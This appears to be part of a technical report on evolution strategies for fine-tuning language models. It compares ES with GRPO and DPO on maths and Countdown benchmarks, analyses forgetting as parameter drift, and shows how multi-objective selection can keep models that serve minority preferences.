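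With only two candidates, the z-scores are always +1 and −1, so one lucky answer can cause a full-sized step. This may help explain a result in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026). When the reward was whether each answer was correct, training with two candidates got worse or collapsed with z-scores. Without z-scores, it worked on grade-school maths and question classification for capable models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The result suggests that some apparent limits on population size come from the normalisation, though Cho and Han do not conclude that two candidates are always enough.

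### Why the update climbs a slope

The average reward of a random candidate around $\theta$ is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\left[R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\right].$$

Salimans and colleagues describe this as a blurred version of the original reward. To find its gradient, write $x=\theta+\sigma\epsilon$ and let $p(x)$ be the probability density of $x$, so that $J(\theta)=\int R(x)\,p(x)\,dx$. Only $p(x)$ depends on $\theta$. Its derivative is $p(x)(x-\theta)/\sigma^2$, which equals $p(x)\,\epsilon/\sigma$, so

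$$\nabla J(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\right].$$

The right-hand side is the reward-weighted average of noise vectors that ES computes. Subtracting the mean reward does not change this average, because the noise averages zero. Dividing by $\sigma_R$ changes only its length. The expected update is therefore approximately $(\alpha\sigma/\sigma_R)\nabla J(\theta)$. In the example, this is $(0.05\times0.1/0.05)\times(0.4,\,0.3)=(0.04,\,0.03)$, which matches the calculation by hand.

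The derivation never differentiates $R$, so the reward can jump. Suppose a panel votes on a model's answer, and the reward is 1 if the answer wins and 0 otherwise. A tiny change in the parameters almost never alters the result, so the ordinary slope is zero nearly everywhere. Now suppose one parameter decides the vote, and the parent's value is one $\sigma$ short of the winning threshold. About 16% of random candidates cross the threshold. If the parent moves half a $\sigma$ closer, about 31% do. The blurred reward therefore has a slope, even though the original reward is flat on both sides of the threshold.

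Gradient-based reinforcement learning can use such rewards too. Methods like GRPO randomly sample different words, then use backpropagation, which works backwards through the network to calculate every parameter's effect. ES randomly changes the parameters instead and only needs to run the model forwards, which saves memory. Salimans and colleagues argue that ES also has an advantage when a task requires many actions before any reward. Unlike the error in the ES estimate, the error in the reinforcement learning estimate tends to grow with the number of actions. Each word in a long response counts as an action, so the argument plausibly applies to language models.

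*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) even classifies ES as a gradient-based method. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives this view some support by proving that, for a broad class of rewards, the ES update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of parameters $d$ grows, provided that $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$. For 7 billion parameters, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is about 0.000012, while Qiu and colleagues set $\sigma$ more than 80 times higher. The theorem describes a limit and does not specify how small $\sigma$ must be for a particular model, so ES and backpropagation may change the parameters differently in practice. Even so, ES follows only the slope of the blurred reward around a single model at a time.

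### Averaging candidates or keeping them

ES has no lasting population. After each update, only the new parent survives. The candidates serve as measurements of the area around it.

This becomes a limitation when two very different models are both good. Suppose one parameter makes a model refuse at one end of its range and present both sides at the other. The panel likes both ends but dislikes the muddled half-refusals in the middle. If ES starts in the middle, a candidate that moves towards refusal and one that moves equally far towards balance get the same high score. Their noise vectors are opposites, so their contributions cancel. Eventually, an uneven sample of noise will push the parent to one side, and ES will keep moving towards that end and away from the other.

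A genetic algorithm keeps candidates from one generation to the next. Such and colleagues tested a simple version on networks with over 4 million parameters, most of which played Atari games. Their algorithm takes the best few candidates as parents and creates each new candidate by copying a randomly chosen parent and adding noise. It also carries the best candidate over unchanged, which is called elitism. It does not use crossover, the mixing of several parents' parameters that many genetic algorithms include.

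With two parents per generation, the algorithm would keep (2.1, 1.1) and (2.1, 0.9) from the four candidates in the table. Three of the next four candidates would be noisy copies of these parents, and the fourth would be (2.1, 1.1) itself. The algorithm does not average candidates, so a model that refuses and a model that balances can coexist.

A population of models can lose a minority view, just as a single model can. Suppose 60% of the panel prefers balanced answers, 40% prefers refusals, and fitness is average approval. Every balancing candidate then scores 0.6 and every refusing one scores 0.4, so selection will remove the refusing models as soon as there are enough balancing ones to fill the parents' places.

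One way to prevent this is novelty search, which ignores the reward and favours candidates whose behaviour is very different from that of earlier candidates. Such and colleagues also tried this method, and it solved a maze in which ES, the ordinary genetic algorithm and two gradient methods failed because the reward led them into dead ends. Novelty alone is a poor goal for an assistant, though, because nonsense can also be novel.

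An archive accounts for both quality and difference by dividing the possible behaviours or scores into regions and keeping the best candidate found in each. When refusals have their own region, a model that refuses competes only with other models that refuse, so it can keep its place however popular the balanced models become. The developer has to choose the regions, and if the archive sorted models only by response length, it could fill with balanced models of different lengths and lose all those that refuse.

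### Searching billions of parameters

ES long looked impractical for large language models because each candidate seemed to need its own copy of the noise, and researchers expected to need more candidates as the number of parameters grew. Several developments have made both problems manageable.

**Random seeds** remove the need to store the noise, because a computer produces the same sequence of "random" numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Salimans and colleagues used this to spread ES over up to 1,440 parallel workers. Each worker had the others' seeds and could recreate their noise, so the workers only had to exchange rewards.

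Qiu and colleagues also use seeds to save memory. At two bytes per number, 30 noise vectors for a 7-billion-parameter model would take up about 420 gigabytes, whereas 30 seeds take up a few hundred bytes at most. Their program adds the noise to the model one layer at a time, scores the model, then recreates the noise from the seed and subtracts it. Seeds can store finished models too. Such and colleagues recorded each evolved network as the list of seeds that produced it, which made the files at least 8,000 times smaller. An archive of evolved language models could use the same method.

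**Small populations** of 30 candidates were enough, though it was not obvious why, since earlier researchers had used thousands for much smaller networks. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model, on small Sudoku puzzles and arithmetic puzzles for 500 updates. Partway through training, almost every candidate scored worse than its parent, yet the parent kept improving.

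The two-parameter example shows how this can happen. If we subtract 0.20 from all four rewards, they become 0.37, 0.31, 0.29 and 0.23. Every candidate is now worse than the parent's 0.50, but the z-scores and the update stay the same. Something similar happens in a large, well-trained model, which random noise damages. In a space with billions of dimensions, nearly all noise vectors have the same length, so they do roughly the same amount of damage, and the remaining differences between candidates still indicate which directions are better.

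Those differences are small compared with the noise in the update. Using a simplified mathematical model, Dailey and colleagues calculate that each update moves about $\alpha$ in the useful direction and about $\alpha\sqrt{(d-1)/N}$ in irrelevant ones. With 7 billion parameters and 30 candidates, the irrelevant movement is about 15,000 times larger than the useful movement. This does little harm because most directions in such a large space hardly affect the language model's performance on the task.

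Adding candidates reduces irrelevant movement without increasing useful movement, so it stops helping once the irrelevant movement is harmless. In the Sudoku experiment, the improvement per update levelled off at about 30 candidates. This is good evidence for the tasks tested, which had automatic and fairly precise rewards. With noisier human judgements, differences between candidates would be harder to detect, and 30 might not be enough.

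Dailey and colleagues also checked whether ES was just following its best candidate. They took the best of 30 noise vectors, scaled it down to the length of a normal update, and moved the model only in that direction. The model improved, but less than with the weighted average. Weaker noise produced more candidates that beat the parent, but it also slowed training, because small, irregular fluctuations in the rewards hid the differences between candidates that were too similar.

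ES requires scoring many responses, even with a small population. In these experiments, each of the 30 candidates answered all 800 puzzles in every round, which made 24,000 responses per update and 12 million over 500 updates. No panel could judge that many political answers, so ES needs a rule or a reward model to replace the panel, whereas DPO can learn from a fixed set of labelled pairs.

**Low-rank noise** lets a graphics processor test many candidates at once. With ordinary noise, every candidate has its own version of each large weight matrix, and the processor spends most of its time moving numbers around. Sarkar and colleagues avoid this with a method called EGGROLL. For a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, they draw two thin random matrices, $A$ with $m$ rows and $B$ with $n$ rows, each with only $r$ columns. The noise matrix is

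$$E=\frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}AB^{\top}.$$

If $m=n=4{,}096$ and $r=1$, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The processor also never has to build $E$. For an input $x$ to the layer, it computes

$$(W+\sigma E)x=Wx+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt r}A(B^\top x).$$

All the candidates share $W$, and each needs only a correction that takes little compute. Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL reaches up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training. For billion-parameter models with large populations, it was about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES.

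A LoRA adapter, a small set of added low-rank weights, limits the total change in each matrix to a few dimensions. EGGROLL can change more dimensions because its update averages many different low-rank matrices. With $r=1$ and a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an update from 30 candidates can change the matrix in at most 30 independent directions, while an update from 4,096 or more candidates can change it in all 4,096.

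Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, examined how this shortcut affects the update. If the reward is roughly linear nearby, noise with $r=1$ at a width of 4,096 makes the variance of the update only 0.098% larger than ordinary noise would. If the reward is quadratic, the expected update equals the true gradient. For more irregular rewards, the update follows a distorted slope, and Kaya and Hashemi constructed an example in which EGGROLL moves away from the best solution. The method therefore has no general guarantee, though the example does not show that the problem occurs in real language models.

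*ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) uses **a smaller search space**. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains LoRA adapters on example answers using ordinary gradients. Each adapter consists of two thin matrices. Singular value decomposition rewrites each matrix as a sum of patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. ESSA freezes the patterns and searches only over their strengths.

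Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with 4 attention matrices each. With adapters of rank 8, each attention matrix has 2 adapter matrices with 8 singular values each, so ESSA adjusts 1,792 numbers instead of 7 billion. It can make existing patterns stronger or weaker but cannot create new ones. If the example answers only refused or gave both sides, the adapters might lack the patterns needed to report the evidence. However, the patterns may matter less than this suggests. When Korotyshova and colleagues replaced them with random ones, accuracy on grade-school maths after the same number of steps was 82.3%, compared with 83.8% with the original patterns.

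With so few dimensions, ESSA can use a more elaborate form of ES called CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains how it works. It draws candidates from a normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(m,\sigma^2C)$, in which $m$ is the centre of the search, $\sigma$ the overall step size and $C$ a matrix that determines the shape of the cloud of candidates. After each generation, the algorithm makes three changes:

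- It moves $m$ to a weighted average of the better candidates, typically the top half.
- It stretches $C$ along the directions in which recent steps succeeded, so that later candidates explore those directions more.
- It increases $\sigma$ if successive steps have pointed the same way and decreases it if they have tended to cancel out.

The matrix $C$ has about 3.2 million entries for 1,800 dimensions. For all 7 billion of the model's parameters, it would have about $5\times10^{19}$, far too many to store. Plain ES doesn't need to store this matrix because it spreads its noise equally in all directions.

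CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, so a candidate with 90% approval counts the same as one with 51% if each comes first in its generation. Like other forms of ES, it follows a single centre and can settle on a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

ESSA's success may not depend on CMA-ES, its elaborate search method. Korotyshova and colleagues found that plain ES in the same small space ended up more accurate than CMA-ES on two maths tests. They kept CMA-ES as a practical default because it made faster early progress and needed less tuning.

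### Objective, optimiser and output

The term "evolutionary" describes a method's optimiser, which is the procedure that improves the training score. Gradient training is another optimiser. The objective and the output are separate choices. The objective determines how people's judgements combine into the score. The output is what users get, which may be one model or several.

| Method | Objective | Optimiser | Output |
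|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fit to pooled preference labels, with a built-in KL penalty | Gradients | One model |
| ES | Usually the average reward, but any score for a whole model is possible | Random changes to all parameters, averaged by score | One model |
| ESSA | Average score from a rule or a reward model | CMA-ES on the singular values of LoRA adapters | One model |
| Archive methods | Separate competition in each region of behaviour or scores | Mutation and selection | Many models |

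Changing only the optimiser does not settle whose preferences count. In the earlier example with five annotators, refusal had the highest fitted reward, and DPO with $\beta=0.1$ would refuse about 95% of the time. ES maximising the same reward would move towards always refusing. The difference comes from the KL penalty in DPO's objective, which a developer could also subtract from the ES reward.

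ES could also train on DPO's own objective. For each candidate, the developer would calculate the DPO loss on the stored preference pairs and use its negative as the fitness. If the search succeeded, the model would treat a 60/40 split much as it would after gradient training, including the jump to 98% when $\beta=0.1$.

The number of models is also a separate choice from whether to use ES or gradients. EM-DPO uses gradients to train a different model for each type of annotator. A developer could also do a separate ES run for each of three groups, with rewards from people who favour refusal, balance or evidence, and offer users all three models.

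The choices constrain each other. DPO needs a differentiable loss, whereas ES can use the result of a vote directly. ESSA can only produce models that can be expressed through the singular values it adjusts. An archive needs many candidates produced with little compute, which evolutionary methods routinely provide.

An experiment that trains one model with ES and another with GRPO on the same reward mainly tests the optimiser. Comparing an archive with a single DPO model changes all three choices at once. If people preferred the archive, it might only be because they had several models to choose from, and several DPO models might have satisfied them just as well.

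## Does evolutionary training perform as well as gradient training?

Arithmetic puzzles can be used to test how well evolutionary search works when nobody disputes the score, because each answer is right or wrong. If ES and a gradient method such as GRPO train the same model on the same puzzles, a gap in accuracy mostly reflects the optimiser and how carefully the researchers tuned it. So far the two have reached similar accuracy, but ES changes the model's parameters far more, and the model sometimes loses unrelated abilities during training.

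### The dispute over Countdown

In Countdown, a model must combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For instance, it could make 103 from 4, 7, 10 and 25 with 4 × 25 + 10 − 7. Qiu and colleagues trained seven open models on this task. They used the same ES setting for all seven but tuned the gradient methods, GRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), separately for each model. PPO is an older form of reinforcement learning that usually trains a second network to estimate the expected reward.

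ES outperformed gradient training on every model. It raised Qwen2.5 3B's score from 10.0% to 60.5%. The best gradient result for that model was 32.5% in the first version of the paper and 43.8% in a revised version with stronger baselines.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They compared Qiu and colleagues' ES code with another implementation of GRPO, training two small models on 200 examples each from Countdown and three maths datasets. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, though the gap was about 4 points or less in all but one of the eight.

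Both studies trained the same two models on Countdown, which helps show where their results differ. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The GRPO figures from the first version of Qiu and colleagues' paper are for the better of two settings.

| Model | Study | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
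| Llama 3.2 1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

On Llama, the two studies report nearly the same result for ES, but the GRPO result is more than twice as high in the second study. On Qwen, both methods did better in the second study, GRPO by 42 points and ES by only 16. The disagreement therefore seems to come mainly from how well each team got GRPO to work. Abdi and colleagues suggest the GRPO implementation, the settings and the evaluation as possible causes. They also report each run's peak validation accuracy, which probably overstates the performance of both methods a little.

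Qiu and colleagues found that GRPO made little progress unless they set its learning rate and KL penalty precisely. Their results are good evidence that ES needs less tuning, but much weaker evidence that it beats a well-tuned gradient method.

A third comparison shows that the ranking also depends on how long ES runs. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3 4B separately on Countdown, competition maths, chemistry questions and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. After 300 updates, ES led GRPO on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. After 100 updates, it was slightly ahead on three and 6.8 points behind on chemistry. They estimate that the shorter ES runs used 3.7 times as much compute as GRPO, and the longer ones 11 times as much. But ES accuracy varied less across three runs on Countdown, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, compared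 with 4.9 for GRPO.

Qiu and colleagues make a weaker claim about harder maths. They trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on competition problems with ES and compared it with three public models that other teams had trained using PPO, GRPO and a GRPO variant. They describe ES as competitive across five benchmarks, but one of the public models had different training data, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser. ES also raised a 3-billion-parameter model's Sudoku accuracy from 2.5% to 69.5%, but there was no gradient baseline, so this shows only that ES can train a model to do the task.

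### First answers and repeated attempts

All these figures measure how often a model's first answer is correct. Researchers also use pass@k, which measures how often at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. ES looks better by this measure.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared ES and GRPO using equal compute. They trained the first two models below on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and tested them on six benchmarks. They trained the third on harder maths and tested it on four maths benchmarks. The figures are average percentages.

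| Model | Attempts | Before training | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 1 | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 32 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO gives the better first answer in all three cases, and ES does better over 32 attempts. On Qwen2.5 7B, ES makes the first answer slightly worse than before training.

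Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, found the same pattern in models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, ES typically matched reinforcement learning at two attempts per problem and outperformed it with more. The finding is more credible because Ba and colleagues work outside the laboratory that Hayes and Qiu share.

The usual explanation is that GRPO directly raises the probability of responses that already score well, so rarer correct solutions become harder to sample. ES favours parameters whose slightly altered copies also do well, and such parameters may allow more than one solution. The two methods can also be used in sequence. In the DeepSeek experiment, Ba and colleagues spent half the updates on ES and half on GRPO. The model scored 52.3% on the first attempt and 79.2% over 32 attempts, close to the better method's score on each measure.

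The maths results don't establish that a model that keeps several routes to a correct answer will also keep several readings of an instruction, including those a minority prefers. A maths checker gives every correct solution full marks, so its scores don't push ES to abandon the rarer ones. When a panel is divided, the majority's answer gets the highest average approval, so training on average approval favours that answer over the others.

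### ESSA against Online DPO, PPO and GRPO

The closest thing to a comparison with DPO comes from tests of ESSA, which searches over the singular values of LoRA adapters. Korotyshova and colleagues tested it on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 7B and on IFEval with Llama 3.1 8B. IFEval uses rules to check whether a response follows instructions such as a length limit or a required keyword. All the methods below except full GRPO started from the same supervised model, and the figures are average test accuracy over five runs.

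| Method | Numbers adjusted (GSM8K / IFEval) | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | – | 72.3% | 45.1% |
| Online DPO | 26 / 34 million | 81.8% | 55.9% |
| PPO | millions | 79.1% | 55.9% |
| GRPO on LoRA adapters | 26 / 34 million | 82.3% | 48.3% |
| ESSA | about 2,000 / 4,000 | 86.7% | 55.5% |
| GRPO on all parameters | 7 / 8 billion | 87.0% | 69.2% |

ESSA beat every other adapter method on GSM8K and roughly tied with Online DPO and PPO on IFEval. Full GRPO matched ESSA on GSM8K and did far better on IFEval. ESSA also evaluated many more responses than adapter GRPO on both tasks. In a separate GSM8K test with smaller adapters and almost equal numbers of responses, ESSA reached 85.3% and adapter GRPO 84.7%, a gap well within the variation between runs. The 4.4-point lead in the table is therefore not a reliable estimate of the optimiser's contribution.

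Online DPO draws fresh responses from the current model throughout training, and a rule or a reward model decides which is better. Standard DPO is offline and learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs. Korotyshova and colleagues left offline DPO out because, they argue, its fixed dataset limits it and it performs worse than online methods. Their table therefore can't show whether ESSA would beat standard DPO for a developer who has conflicting human labels and can't collect more. These two tasks also had no human labels that could conflict, since rules decided what counted as success.

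Korotyshova and colleagues isolated the effect of the optimiser better in a further experiment, where they trained the same singular values with GRPO instead of evolutionary search. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, GRPO scored between 32% and 51% depending on the size of the adapters, while ESSA scored 72.3% with the smallest adapters. Evolutionary search is clearly better in this restricted space, but a developer who uses gradients doesn't need to restrict training to a few thousand numbers.

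The two methods perform more similarly on larger models. On six maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5 32B averaged 44.0% on single answers after ESSA and 42.5% after adapter GRPO, and both reached 60.2% with eight attempts. ESSA therefore didn't show the advantage that full-parameter ES has when a model is allowed repeated attempts. Its main benefit at this size was speed. On 128 processors, ESSA was 7.8 times faster than GRPO at bringing the model to 83.5% on MATH500. Korotyshova and colleagues kept GRPO's batch size fixed, so a better GRPO configuration might narrow that gap.

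Two of their tests come closer to human preferences. On HelpSteer2, a dataset about the quality of assistants' responses, a reward model supplied the score. ESSA and adapter GRPO both improved on the supervised model and made responses longer, by 19% and 15% respectively. Entropy, which measures how unpredictable a model's text is, rose from 0.64 to 0.74 under ESSA and to 1.97 under GRPO. GRPO therefore doesn't always narrow a model's output, although it reduced entropy in Ba and colleagues' maths experiments.

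The other test used HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. ESSA earned a higher reward than GRPO, but GPT-4o, which was not used in training, preferred each method's response in 12% of cases and judged the rest ties. The higher reward apparently did not reflect an improvement that an outside judge could detect. Both tests used a single reward model to represent all the annotators, so the results don't show how either method treats a minority.

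### Learning one task and losing another

A model can improve on the task it is training on while getting worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Abdi and colleagues tested for this by training Qwen2.5 1.5B on Countdown and measuring its accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. ES nearly reached its best Countdown accuracy after about 200 updates. Further training barely improved Countdown accuracy, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy held steady.

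After 500 updates, ES had also moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far from their starting values as GRPO had. ES changed most of the parameters, while GRPO left roughly 95% of them practically unchanged. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to these large, widespread changes, but their evidence comes from one model, one training task and one test of earlier ability.

Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on their four tasks in sequence, with 100 ES updates for each, and tested it on two benchmarks not used in training. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. The IFEval score rose 2.2 points under ES and fell 1.3 points under GRPO.

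The MMLU result deserves more weight than the IFEval result. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a change of 2.2 points is about 12 prompts and could easily be chance. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so a fall of 3.7 points is about 520 questions. Hoy and colleagues had switched off GRPO's KL penalty, so that penalty can't have protected GRPO's MMLU score.

Ba and colleagues dispute that large changes cause forgetting. Their ES models moved 41 to 44 times as far as their GRPO models, yet mostly kept their other abilities. When the DeepSeek model was trained only on maths, for example, its average first-attempt accuracy on science, coding, common-sense and Countdown questions rose from 42.9% to 44.0% with ES and to 45.6% with GRPO. Ba and colleagues suspect that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted its small training set.

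That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit the MMLU result well. Hoy and colleagues also used only 200 prompts per task and saw no overfitting when they trained on each task separately. The studies also differ in their models, training lengths and benchmarks, any of which could matter. ES seems to put unrelated abilities at greater risk, though some training runs show no such damage.

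### Why ES wanders

Hoy and colleagues explain the large changes as a random walk. If a parameter has no effect on the reward, its gradient is zero, so a gradient method leaves it unchanged. ES still changes it, because ES adds noise to every parameter and the weighted average of $N$ noise values is almost never exactly zero.

With step size $\alpha$, each ES update changes such a parameter by $\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i Z_i\,\epsilon_i$. The noise values $\epsilon_i$ are independent with variance 1, and the squares of $N$ z-scores always add up to $N$. The sum therefore has variance $N$, and the update has variance $\alpha^2/N$. With $d$ parameters of this kind, the expected squared length of one update is $\alpha^2d/N$. Successive updates point in unrelated directions, so their squared lengths add up. After $T$ updates,

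$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|^2\right]=\frac{\alpha^2dT}{N}.$$

A real model has some parameters that do affect the reward, but Hoy and colleagues argue that they are too few to change the total much. For Qwen3 4B, $d$ is about 4.02 billion, and they used $\alpha=0.00075$ and $N=30$. Each update should then add about 75.4 to the squared distance. The formula has no constants to fit, so it makes a prediction that the sequence of four tasks can test:

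| Tasks completed | ES updates | Predicted distance | Measured, ES | Measured, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 86.8 | 87.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 200 | 122.8 | 122.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 300 | 150.4 | 150.0 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 400 | 173.7 | 173.0 | 1.8 |

This close agreement means that nearly all the distance an ES model moves is unrelated to the task, even as a tiny useful component raises its accuracy. Dailey and colleagues describe the same effect within a single update in their calculation of useful and irrelevant movement.

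Other measurements fit this account. The parameter changes from ES and GRPO are almost at right angles. When Hoy and colleagues blended the parameters of the two trained models in various proportions, the blends were about as accurate as the originals. This is expected if the two models differ mainly in ways that don't affect performance on the trained tasks.

However, the trained tasks may ignore a parameter that other abilities need. To test this, Hoy and colleagues moved the model by set distances along the ES direction, the GRPO direction and random directions. On MMLU and IFEval, moving along the ES direction did about as much damage as moving in a random one. The GRPO direction did more damage for the same distance, but GRPO training moves the model only about 1% as far as ES does. They picture the model's existing abilities as a broad plateau, where the model can move some way before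 reaching an edge. If so, Ba and colleagues' models may have stayed on the plateau.

The formula also shows what a developer can do about the drift:

- Doubling the number of updates doubles the squared distance, so the model ends up about 41% further from where it started.
- Doubling the population halves the squared distance, which brings the model about 29% closer.
- Doubling both leaves the distance unchanged, at four times the number of responses to score.

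The step size $\alpha$ also affects drift. In Dailey and colleagues' simplified model, useful movement per update is proportional to $\alpha$ and doesn't depend on the population size. Halving $\alpha$ and doubling the number of updates therefore keeps the useful movement the same while halving the squared drift. This takes as much compute as doubling the population and has the same effect, provided that the reward is precise enough to guide such small steps.

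Small populations therefore look less attractive. Ba and colleagues found that a population of 16 earned almost the same reward on GSM8K as one of 64 with models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. According to the formula, the smaller population would leave the model twice as far from its starting point, and this wouldn't show in the training reward.

### Reducing the damage

The simplest remedy is to stop training earlier. When Hoy and colleagues gave each of the four tasks 300 ES updates, accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped sharply during later training. With 100 updates per task, it dropped much less. The formula gives final distances of about 301 for the longer runs and 174 for the shorter ones. The shorter runs lowered accuracy only slightly on three of the tasks, but in single-task training, chemistry accuracy was 68.1% after 100 updates and 76.5% after 300.

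Stopping early didn't remove the problem either. Over three runs of the shorter schedule, average Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% just after the model learned the task to 64.9% at the end of the sequence. In a single run with Llama 3.2 3B, it fell from 37.4% to 20.3%. Under GRPO, accuracy rose slightly in both cases.

After training, Ba and colleagues reset every parameter that ES had moved by 0.0015 or less to its original value. This undid 78% to 93% of the parameter changes, depending on the model, and accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable. The reset shortened the total distance the parameters had moved by only 14% to 39%, because the larger changes account for most of it. Ba and colleagues did this to find out which changes matter, so the reset is a promising way to reduce forgetting but not a proven one.

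Both teams' measurements suggest that some of the useful changes are in the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network. Ba and colleagues found the largest ES changes mainly in these layers and the attention layers. Hoy and colleagues found that the big weight matrices followed the random walk almost exactly, while the normalisation parameters did not.

Another approach is to search fewer dimensions from the start, since the drift grows with $d$. ESSA does this, and on HelpSteer2 its adapters moved less than GRPO's, with a relative drift of 2.4 against 4.2. (It uses CMA-ES, so the random-walk formula doesn't apply exactly.)

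In *Hyper-ES*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use gradients to choose the dimensions to search. They do several seven-step GRPO runs on different parts of the training data and keep the change from each. CMA-ES then searches for the best way to combine these changes layer by layer, which means tuning 960 numbers for a model with half a billion parameters. Their method beat adapter GRPO by about 1% on maths benchmarks with 10% fewer gradient updates, but it gives up the main practical attraction of ES by relying on gradients. They tested it only on maths, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, so its effect on forgetting is uncertain.

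Developers can also include old abilities in the fitness score. *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks* (2026) tested this with simulated robots that learned several ways of moving, one after another. Ordinary ES adapted to each new task but forgot the earlier ones badly. Replay, which mixes earlier tasks into the current training, helped the robots retain much more, but too much replay made them worse at learning new tasks. For a language model, replay would mean scoring every candidate on some old prompts as well as the new ones, so that parameters that don't matter for the new task would still affect the reward.

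## Can a population of models preserve several interpretations?

Selecting models by average approval tends to remove those that serve a minority. Multi-objective evolution can avoid this by scoring each candidate separately on each goal and selecting without adding the scores together.

### Selecting models without adding up their scores

Suppose a developer has six models and two panels. One panel reads the neutrality instruction as R (refuse), and the other reads it as G (give both sides equal space). Each panel scores each model by the share of its members who approve of the model's answers on carbon taxes.

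| Model | Typical answer | R panel | G panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Refuses, but lists reading from both sides | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | Summarises each side in one line | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | Gives both sides at length | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | Starts to answer, then refuses | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 6 | Rambles | 0.2 | 0.2 |

One model dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Model 3 dominates Model 5, which dominates Model 6. No model dominates any of Models 1 to 4, so these four form the Pareto front. Moving from one to another always lowers approval from one of the panels.

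The Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II) turns dominance into a ranking. It gives Models 1 to 4 the top rank, sets them aside, finds the front among the rest (Model 5), and repeats (Model 6). If only three models can survive, the algorithm has to drop one from the top rank, and it uses crowding distance to decide which. For each objective, it takes the gap between a model's two neighbours on the front and divides it by the front's full range. It then adds up the results:

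$$d_2=\frac{0.9-0.4}{0.8}+\frac{0.4-0.1}{0.8}=1.00,\qquad d_3=\frac{0.8-0.1}{0.8}+\frac{0.9-0.3}{0.8}\approx1.63.$$

Models 1 and 4 are at the two ends of the front, so they get an infinite distance and always stay. Model 2 is removed because it is close to Model 1.

The calculation doesn't use the size of each group, so Model 1 would survive even if 99% of the public sided with the G panel. But this protection covers only groups that have their own objective. If nobody scores the models for B (report the evidence), a model that follows B survives only if it happens to do well on R or G.

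A grid archive keeps one model in each cell of a grid of scores. With cells 0.5 wide, Models 1 and 2 fall in the same cell, Model 4 has its own, and the archive keeps Model 3 over Models 5 and 6 in a third. With cells 0.1 wide, the archive keeps all six models, including Model 6, which Models 2, 3 and 5 all beat on both scores. An archive with many filled cells may therefore contain many models that nobody should use.

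Quality-diversity algorithms such as MAP-Elites can group models into cells by behaviour, for example by how often a model refuses, and keep the best model in each cell. Two models with identical scores can then both survive if their behaviour places them in different cells.

### When does a weighted sum miss a compromise?

A developer could also give the R panel's approval a weight $w$ and the G panel's a weight $1-w$, and choose the model with the highest total. Model 4 wins if $w$ is below about 0.46, Model 1 wins if it is above about 0.67, and Model 2 wins in between. Model 3 never wins, because its total is 0.4 whatever the weight, and the best of the others always reaches at least 0.53.

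Model 3 sits in a dip in the front, below the straight line between Models 2 and 4. The dip makes the front non-convex, and no weight will select a model inside the dip. NSGA-II kept Model 3 because the algorithm selects models only by whether another model dominates them and how close their neighbours are.

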